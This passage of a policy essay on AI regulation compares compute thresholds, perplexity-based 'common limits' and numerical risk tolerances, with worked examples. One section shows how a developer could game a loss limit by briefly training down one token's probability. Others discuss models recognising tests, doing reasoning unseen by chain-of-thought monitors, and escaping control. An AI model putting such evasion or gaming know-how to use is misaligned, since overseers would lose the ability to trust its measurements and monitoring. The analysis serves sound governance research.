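California's statute includes it, along with fine-tuning and any other "material modifications" the developer makes. Unlike California's statute, the preamble to the EU's AI Act also mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate text and 6 × 10²⁵ to train on it would have a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ by the European method, but might argue in California that only the 6 × 10²⁵ counts.

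Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for each token, generating those tokens takes another 5 × 10²⁴. The total is 5.6 × 10²⁴, which is below 10²⁵ but leaves out the teacher's own training, even if that took 2 × 10²⁶. Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would fix this, but every small model with a large teacher would then count as a frontier model, including many that are harmless.

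Other companies can also modify a model after its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute used for all the reinforcement learning in the example above.

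None of the thresholds counts computation at run time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed developers would advance capabilities by scaling up pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser shows how much run-time computation can matter. A user limited to ten minutes of the model's time would have had a much less dangerous tool, even though its training compute was the same.

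### More ability from the same computation

Developers also keep getting more capability from each training operation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and some used much less. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), they included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research.

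As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes the disclosure harder to dismiss. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, but the duty to publish a safety report with each new frontier model would not apply to the Claude models below the compute threshold.

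Algorithmic improvements compound quickly. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a developer in 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2023 with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 27 times less compute. A 2026 model below even the European threshold could therefore match a 2023 model just above the American one. The threefold rate is only illustrative, but a slower steady gain would have the same effect over a longer period.

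McCandlish said that using 10²⁶ FLOP as the only test could miss capable models. 凤凰网 also reports his view that this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, though he acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently, so the company doesn't seem to be proposing the change to help itself.

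### Compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. They need computation only to select the models that regulators should examine, not to measure danger. Aviation regulators use weight in a similar way. The FAA certifies airplanes of up to 19,000 pounds with no more than 19 passenger seats under a separate, more flexible set of rules. An airplane's weight helps determine which rules the FAA uses to judge its safety, but exceeding 19,000 pounds does not in itself make the airplane unsafe.

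Compute suits this purpose well. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training, so it can prepare for its legal duties, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model to test. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold spares universities and small companies. And a developer can't easily reduce the compute it uses without giving up something it wants, except by becoming more efficient.

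As with evaluations, missing a dangerous model is far worse than covering a harmless one, because a missed model might get no scrutiny from outside the company. This favours a low threshold and some way to cover models that fall below it. The EU has both and California has neither, so the defence works better for the EU's rule than for California's.

The defence also concedes that compute cannot be the criterion. Once a regulator has selected a model for scrutiny, someone still has to judge whether its risks are acceptable. Training compute doesn't help with that judgement, because a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that has excellent safeguards may be safer than one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that has no safeguards.

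### How perplexity measures prediction

The second number measures what training achieved instead of what went into it. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Testers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. For a text of n tokens, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

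Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or, when they measure it after pretraining, the pretraining loss. Lower scores are better. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here about 2.15, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

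Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that perplexity, a simple measure, is the key to understanding progress in AI. He says most of the field's techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor, since a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only what it would guess wrong. OpenAI also published its own measurements, although Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

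OpenAI's main test set consists of computer code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on it and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's scores have since fallen below 0.8, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

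### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7. He does not know what they will be, and suspects developers may not yet be testing for them. He also expects that, by then, the main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested.

His essay proposes that developers should have shared norms for evaluating such models, and for challenging the safety cases behind them, by the time anyone first uses the models. It also proposes that developers should agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning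 for signs of trouble.

Pachocki forecasts that new abilities will appear in the window of 0.68 to 0.7, but the essay names no cut-off at which development should stop. After critics objected to the details, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

A real limit would first have to specify its unit. The figures are log-perplexities, which researchers normally calculate with natural logarithms. On that basis, 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.01 and 0.68 to about 1.97. Perplexity itself can't be 0.7, because even a perfect predictor scores 1. A loss of 0.7 in natural logarithms is about 1.01 in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, so a developer that reported in bits would seem far from a limit it had already reached.

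### Different tokens, different scores

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. The software that does this is a tokenizer. Take two invented models that predict the same document. The first one's tokenizer divides it into 1,300 tokens, and the second one's into 1,700:

| | Tokens | Log-perplexity per token | Total for the document |
|---|---|---|---|
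| First model | 1,300 | 0.70 | 910 |
| Second model | 1,700 | 0.55 | 935 |

The first model is the better predictor because its total error over the document is smaller. The second model seems far better because its score per token is lower, but that score is averaged over more predictions, many of them easy, such as the end of a word it had already begun.

Davidmanheim objected on the day the essay appeared that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to it than they are. He thought that people trying in good faith to agree on a common rule should not leave their rivals to explain why it needs adjusting.

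The OpenAI employees were right that the adjustment was not hard. Testers can divide each model's total loss by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters, or express every score in one tokenizer's units. Taylor and McCoy used the second method in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, multiplying a model's log-perplexity by its own token count and dividing by the reference tokenizer's count. In the invented example, the second model's score in the first one's units is 0.55 × 1,700 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 0.72, worse than the first model's 0.70.

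Taylor and McCoy tested models with published weights on the same set of Wikipedia articles. Mixtral 8x7B had a perplexity of 4.10 and seemed to beat Gemma 3 27B, which had 4.74. But Mixtral's tokenizer had produced 11 percent more tokens than Gemma's. After Taylor and McCoy adjusted for this, the order reversed, with 4.99 for Mixtral and 4.90 for Gemma.

Even small differences between tokenizers would matter for a limit near 0.7. A tokenizer that produces 3 percent more tokens moves an otherwise identical model from 0.70 to 0.68, the full width of Pachocki's window. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct its own series for the switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

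Normalisation works only if everyone uses the same text. Anthropic published its own loss curve in response to Pachocki, but measured its models on its own code. The two companies' figures are therefore not comparable, though the slopes of their curves are, according to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). An industry limit would need a shared test set that no developer had trained on. Someone would also have to keep the set secret and replace it regularly, because developers keep training on new text.

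The choice of test text may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that OpenAI's measurements on code could exaggerate recent progress, because newer models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov scored open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that scores on the three correlated strongly. Scores on individual datasets sometimes agreed less well, so a shared test should use several datasets.

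### How a developer could game a limit

Developers usually want low loss, but a developer close to a limit would want a higher loss without a weaker model. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought this would be easy to achieve. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to a token that does occur, but it can otherwise be as capable as any other model.

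A developer could also use a subtler trick. Suppose one common formatting token makes up 1 percent of the test text. If the developer trained a model to give that token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.9, the log-perplexity would rise by 0.01 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.01) ≈ 0.045. A model at 0.67, beyond the whole of Pachocki's window, would then score about 0.715 and appear not to have reached the window. The developer could undo the change after the measurement with a little further training.

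Davidmanheim answered that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging a model's score on a known dataset would be trivial. Keeping the test text secret would help against this. An auditor with access to the model could also check its loss on each token, where a sudden failure on one common symbol would stand out. A developer that made many small changes to its mix of training data, each with an innocent explanation, would be harder to detect.

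Honest models can also get misleading scores, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 paper by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind, analyses a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence. If it is right 80 percent of the time and gives its answers a probability of 80 percent, its log-perplexity is:

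−0.80 × ln 0.80 − 0.20 × ln 0.20 ≈ 0.50

A model that is right 85 percent of the time but gives its answers a probability of 99 percent scores worse:

−0.85 × ln 0.99 − 0.15 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.70

Under a limit of 0.6, the more accurate model would be allowed and the less accurate one would not.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that averaging can hide mistakes. If a model of a common type copies some very long string of bits with complete confidence, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity is close to zero, because the mistake affects too few tokens to noticeably raise the average. This matters for dangerous tasks, where success may depend on a few decisive steps in a long, otherwise routine plan. A large improvement on those steps might change the average very little.

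### Progress after pretraining

Even if no developer gamed it in bad faith, a limit on loss would miss much of the progress that developers make openly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The following figures for OpenAI's models come from oaoage. The capability index combines a model's performance on many tests.

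| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

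Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in OpenAI's graph, although they were released almost three years apart. During that period, OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk. A limit on prediction loss would have given no warning of this, because most of the progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He modelled the capability of 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, as a function of base-model perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. The 95 percent interval for that share runs from 35 to 75 percent. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, such a limit could at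 most halve the rate of progress.

It might slow progress by less than that, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more people and computation into reinforcement learning. The historical trend doesn't capture this shift. Kaplan's third objection is that such a shift could make development more dangerous.

### The case for loss

Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this criticism, because it would base limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Ivanov did not think the result made the proposal bad because, in his view, halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount.

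Loss also reflects algorithmic improvements that a compute measure misses. A better pretraining algorithm lets a developer train a more capable model with the same compute, but it also lowers the loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure for limiting development. A company can also track loss throughout a training run and stop when the loss falls to a set limit, whereas most evaluations of dangerous capabilities need a model that can already follow instructions.

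The best evidence for using prediction loss as a criterion concerns one particular danger. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models built on better predictors can do more work without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss more of what they do. If that relationship is reliable, a limit on loss would roughly limit how much a model can do unseen, which is close to what Pachocki wants developers to bring under control before going further. Such a limit would be a much weaker guide to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

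Kaplan supports shared measures but wants developers to combine several. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI. Combining measures would cover more of the danger, but developers would need some of the judgement that a single number avoids, because they would have to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

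### Limiting research instead of models

Stein-Perlman objected to any limit on models themselves. During a pause in training, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and progress could jump when the pause ended or when someone stole their work. He would prefer to cap the computation companies use to improve AI.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out such a plan. Companies would regularly disclose how they use computation, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and a cap would move computation from capabilities research to uses such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

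This cap uses compute for a different purpose from the legal thresholds, and a company could not get around it through distillation or a better algorithm. But the auditor would have to decide which work counts as capabilities research. For example, training a model to find flaws in other models' reasoning could be safety research, but it could also make the model a better researcher. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition on which reasonable experts should largely agree. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, which would remove the ambiguity but also the incentive to do more safety research.

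### How checkable the two numbers are

| Test | Training compute | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Yes, in law | No, since developers have agreed on no limit, test text or unit |
| Open to outside evidence | In principle, from chip logs and training records | In principle, with access to the base model and a secret test set |
| Consistent between reviewers | Yes, apart from close cases and disputes over what to include | Yes, after normalisation on the same text |
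| Tied to harm | Weakly, and the link changes every year | Weakly, except perhaps for hidden reasoning |
| Followed by a stated action | Yes, legal duties, but no limit on risk | Only a proposed halt, with no defined end |

Compute does much better than capability thresholds on the first and third tests. A developer can't change a compute threshold set by statute after seeing its own results, and reviewers who disagree about a model's total training compute can usually trace the difference to a particular assumption.

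Outside verification is more of a problem in practice. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish disclosed only an upper bound for most of Anthropic's models in a year, so the public cannot check which of them were close to the threshold. Loss figures are just as sensitive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published measurements nobody else can reproduce. But a regulator could require access to both numbers without learning much about how a company trains its models, which makes them easier to audit than a survey of employees or a confidential biology test.

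Neither training compute nor prediction loss has a stable connection with harm. Better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can achieve, and reinforcement learning changes what a model with a given loss can do. Even if the connection were stable, someone would still have to find out which abilities appear at which value. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who remarked that nobody had predicted where on OpenAI's scale each capability would appear. Nobody can yet justify stopping at a loss of 0.70 instead of 0.72 in the way an aviation engineer can justify keeping the chance of a catastrophe below one in a billion per flight hour.

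Compute thresholds and Pachocki's limit differ most in the actions they require. A developer that crosses a compute threshold must test and report, but can keep scaling. Pachocki's limit would require developers to stop until they reached a milestone that nobody has defined. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming would be safe. Developers would then need to agree on what counts as an adequate successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and that decision would depend on expert judgement as much as any of their capability thresholds do.

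## Could a numerical risk tolerance serve as the criterion?

Several researchers have proposed numerical risk tolerances for AI, which would cap the probability of a stated harm over a stated period. Most of them describe the form of the tolerance but leave others to set the number.

### The proposed figures

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest limiting how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Their example uses letters instead of numbers for the amount of damage and the permitted increase.

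In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, give numerical risk tolerances, but only as illustrations. One is a 10 percent limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At exactly that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in a decade would be about 65 percent, so it is hard to imagine a government adopting the figure. Another, which they call fictional, is a limit of 1 percent a year on the risk of $500 million in economic damage.

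Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly avoided probabilities in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They would consider the risk from weapons intolerable once a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. They want whoever applies their thresholds to add an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

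The strictest figure, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is for human extinction. PC Gamer quotes his testimony that humanity would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he took 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and argued that the limit for extinction should be 10 to 100 times lower.

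Russell's starting point is debatable, since the US benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times higher. But there are other ways to defend his limit. A 1-in-100-million yearly chance of extinction gives everyone alive the same chance of dying from it. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators set the limit for an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million a year, so Russell's limit is 100 times stricter. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which is a reason to be stricter.

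Russell contrasts his limit with the estimates of AI executives, such as the 10 percent chance of catastrophe given by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. That estimate has no time period. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would be about 0.2 percent a year, and over 10 years, about 1 percent. Both are at least 200,000 times Russell's limit, so the missing period makes little difference to his argument. But a regulator would need to know the period to decide whether a company had met a limit of, say, 0.5 percent a year.

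### How analysts build a risk estimate

An analyst who wants to compare a model with a tolerance starts with a scenario, which specifies who attacks what, and how. The usual formula, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives it, is:

risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success. To find how much risk a model adds, the analyst compares the expected annual harm with and without it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from small companies, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each input by half, the expected damage would rise to about $34 million a year.

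The formula gives an average, so a 1-in-a-million chance of killing a million people counts the same as the certain death of one person. A tolerance can avoid this by fixing the size of the harm and limiting only its probability. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more often set several such limits, with lower probabilities for larger numbers of deaths.

An attack's chance of success is usually the product of the chances of its steps. If an attack has eight necessary steps and each succeeds 80 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 17 percent of the time. Raising each step to 90 percent raises the total to about 43 percent. A model that helps a little with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that greatly improves a single step.

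This calculation also depends on how the steps are related. If two steps each succeed 10 percent of the time, both succeed 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but 10 percent of the time if the same attackers always succeed at both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified because AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling the relationships takes a lot of work, since ten inputs have 45 possible pairs.

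When there are no records, analysts ask experts for estimates, a process called expert elicitation. Each expert typically gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, discusses the reasons with the others, and then revises the figures. A computer draws thousands of random combinations of values from these ranges and calculates the risk for each, which gives a spread of possible risks instead of a single number.

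### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. They took the starting values mainly from records that predate criminals' widespread use of AI. Then they estimated how the values would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

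The researchers asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, then repeated the exercise after a discussion. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five invented experts.

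The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value three times lower than the starting value, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts have reason to be less certain when their estimates are far from the group's average, but only some of the nine gave wider ranges in those cases. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts.

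The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6 percent on average, but some of their quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so in the ransomware scenario the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

The simulated experts estimated that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The decreases may partly be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting values had. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that other experts could identify which inputs they disagree with.

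### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the final probability directly, without estimating the separate inputs. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the year as 2028.

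The institute also asked people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the participants saw the result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an epidemic converged, and most fell slightly. They also predicted that the chance of an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, though nobody can check this yet. They evidently expected much of the laboratory advantage not to carry over into epidemic risk.

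### Two estimates a hundredfold apart

Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides a model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Two analysts agree that the model raises novices' success rate at the laboratory work from 10 to 20 percent. They disagree about how many people will attempt an attack and how often those who succeed in the laboratory would also manage the steps nobody can test, such as obtaining materials unnoticed and releasing the weapon.

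| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 2 |
| Added success in the laboratory | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Chance of managing the other steps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Added chance of success per attempt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Added chance of an attack per year | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Verdict | Fails, at 20 times the limit | Passes, at a fifth of the limit |

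The analysts differ tenfold on each of two inputs, so their final estimates differ a hundredfold. We are unlikely to learn from experience soon which of them is right. The pessimist would expect one additional attack every 500 years and the optimist one every 50,000. Ten years without such an attack would be about 98 percent likely if the pessimist is right and 99.98 percent likely if the optimist is.

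A regulator could still reach a verdict by using a rule for handling disagreement. The average of the two estimates is about ten times the limit. The geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives less weight to the higher figure, is twice the limit, so the model would fail under either rule. But if both estimates were one-fifth as large, the model would fail on the average and pass on the geometric mean. The regulator would therefore have to choose the rule before seeing the estimates. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing a threshold with either the average or the upper end of the range, and these can also lead to different verdicts.

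### Deciding directly or setting capability thresholds

In the example, the regulator compares the tolerance directly with a risk estimate for a particular model. Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for such decisions. They recommend that companies use a tolerance mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely primarily on those thresholds, because testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than its risk.

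To set a capability threshold this way, an analyst works backwards from the tolerance. With 20 attempts a year, the pessimist can allow the model to add at most 1 in 200,000 to each attempt's chance of success. Since the untestable steps succeed 1 time in 1,000, the model may raise novices' success in the laboratory by at most half a percentage point. The same calculation with the optimist's figures gives a limit of 50 percentage points.

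The hundredfold disagreement is now about where to set the capability threshold, but a regulator could settle it once, before anyone knew how the next model would perform. It would settle on the number of attempts and the chance of managing the other steps, and testers would then have a single cut-off to apply. The pessimist's cut-off would be impractical, because even a trial with 200 people per group could not reliably detect a rise of half a point. A regulator that accepted the pessimist's assumptions would have to assume that any capable model was above the threshold and turn to the safeguards.

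A tolerance also helps to specify how effective safeguards must be. Murray and colleagues criticise the existing frameworks because a company that does not measure risk cannot show how much its safeguards reduce it. On the pessimist's figures, safeguards would have to prevent 19 out of every 20 additional attacks to bring the model within the limit. That is a much clearer requirement than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Campos and colleagues would have a developer's framework pair each capability threshold with a measured level of protection that keeps the risk within the tolerance. A developer that could not achieve that protection would have to pause development.

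### Estimating without a record of catastrophes

The most serious objection to a tolerance is that analysts have no catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. They would need about 30,000 years without an attack to be 95 percent confident, on that evidence alone, that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, note that nobody can validate a model of unprecedented disasters until the disasters happen, but the model is meant to help prevent them.

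The best reply is that analysts can check parts of an estimate even if they can't check the whole. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, breach reports and similar records in cybersecurity provide evidence on all three inputs, so analysts can correct a bad estimate. Murray and colleagues point out that these records are incomplete, because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. The records are still far better than those for past biological attacks, which are few and differ greatly in attacker, agent and delivery method. A tolerance for the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud would therefore be much easier to apply than one for pandemics.

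Analysts can also learn from how an estimate changes with its inputs and assumptions. If a large change in one input barely affects the result, an error in that input matters little. If several models built on different assumptions point to the same safeguard as the most helpful, a company can act on that even when their estimates of the total risk differ.

Risk models also leave things out. Workshop participants suggested that many current models may provide minimum estimates, because they cover only a few of the ways an attack could happen. If its inputs are sound, such an estimate can show that a developer has exceeded a tolerance, but not that it has stayed within one, since the omitted scenarios might push the total risk over the limit. A regulator could partly compensate by setting a stricter limit for estimates that cover fewer scenarios, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

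### False precision and hidden assumptions

A figure such as 0.002 can look like a measurement even when it is the product of three guesses. A more detailed model can make this worse. Workshop participants doubted that complex models were worthwhile with such poor data, because each extra input adds another weak assumption. Analysts could avoid some false precision by publishing ranges and rounding results to the nearest power of ten.

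A criterion stated in words still depends on these guesses, however. Suppose a company decides that a model gives "significant" help if it raises novices' success in the laboratory by 15 percentage points, and it releases a model that raises it by 14. With the pessimist's other figures, the company has accepted a yearly risk of 20 × 0.14 × 0.001 = 0.0028, which is 28 times the limit in the example. With the optimist's, it has accepted 0.000028, which is below the limit. The company may never have considered how many people would attempt an attack, but its decision is reasonable only if few enough would. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues, companies without an explicit tolerance still define acceptable risk through the safeguards they choose, in a way that is hard for outsiders to scrutinise.

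This is a strong argument for publishing risk estimates, but a weaker one for making decisions depend on them. A company that published the pessimist's and the optimist's assumptions would show its critics what to dispute. The argument gives a regulator less reason to stop a release because the estimate was 0.00011 instead of 0.00009. Many industries avoid such a sharp line by using two limits. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, risk below the lower limit is acceptable, and the company must reduce any risk between the two as far as is reasonably practicable.

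### Estimates by people who want a pass

A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which they could do without lying. An analyst who halved each of five inputs would cut the result by a factor of 32, more than enough to bring the pessimist's estimate under the limit. Each halving would look small compared with the disagreements among Murray's nine experts.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the risk estimate among assessors so that none of them controls the result. For a biological attack, separate groups could estimate how much a model helps an attacker come up with the idea, acquire materials, grow and prepare the agent, and release it. No group would know whether its estimate would push the total over the limit. A regulator could also make its own estimates. Governments have intelligence that companies lack about the number and abilities of potential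 attackers, while companies know more about their models, so neither can produce a good estimate alone.

Replacing the experts with AI would not remove the conflict of interest. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when language models estimate the dangers of similar models. In Murray's study, the simulated experts also gave lower estimates than the human ones, so a company could reduce its reported risk by choosing simulated experts, the cheaper method.

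Qualitative thresholds are vulnerable to the same pressure, since a company that wants to release a model can decide that the model's help is not "significant". If the company changes a number, outsiders can at least see the change, and the company has to explain it.

### Limiting total risk or added risk

A tolerance could limit the total probability of a harm, or only the risk that AI adds. A limit on the total would be hard to apply to biological attacks. The median specialist in the forecasting study put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent a year before the additional AI abilities, which is already 30 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. No developer could meet that limit, even by closing down. For a danger that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control, the total and the added risk are the same.

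Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to limit the added risk, expressed in percentage points, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. But whether a model meets the limit then depends on the baseline it is compared with. If each new model adds 0.00009 to the yearly risk compared with the model before it, every release stays under a limit of 0.0001, and after ten releases the total increase is 0.0009, nine times the limit.

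*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk rises undetected. Raman and colleagues are especially concerned about models whose weights anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, so comparing new models with earlier releases would make each mistake part of the baseline for the next release.

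The most defensible tolerance would limit how far all AI models together raise risk above a fixed estimate of its level before generative AI. This would prevent gradual increases and would not blame developers for dangers that existed before them. But someone would have to divide the permitted risk among companies. Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a risk "budget" that a developer can allocate among different abilities, and a regulator could give each company a share of a larger budget.

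Equal shares would not work well for misuse, because attackers can choose their model. If five companies offer equally capable models and one has poor safeguards, most attackers will go to that one, and stronger protection at the other four will hardly lower the total risk. A common minimum standard of protection, strict enough to keep the combined risk within the limit, would be more practical. It would also stop a company from using a careless rival as an excuse for weak safeguards.

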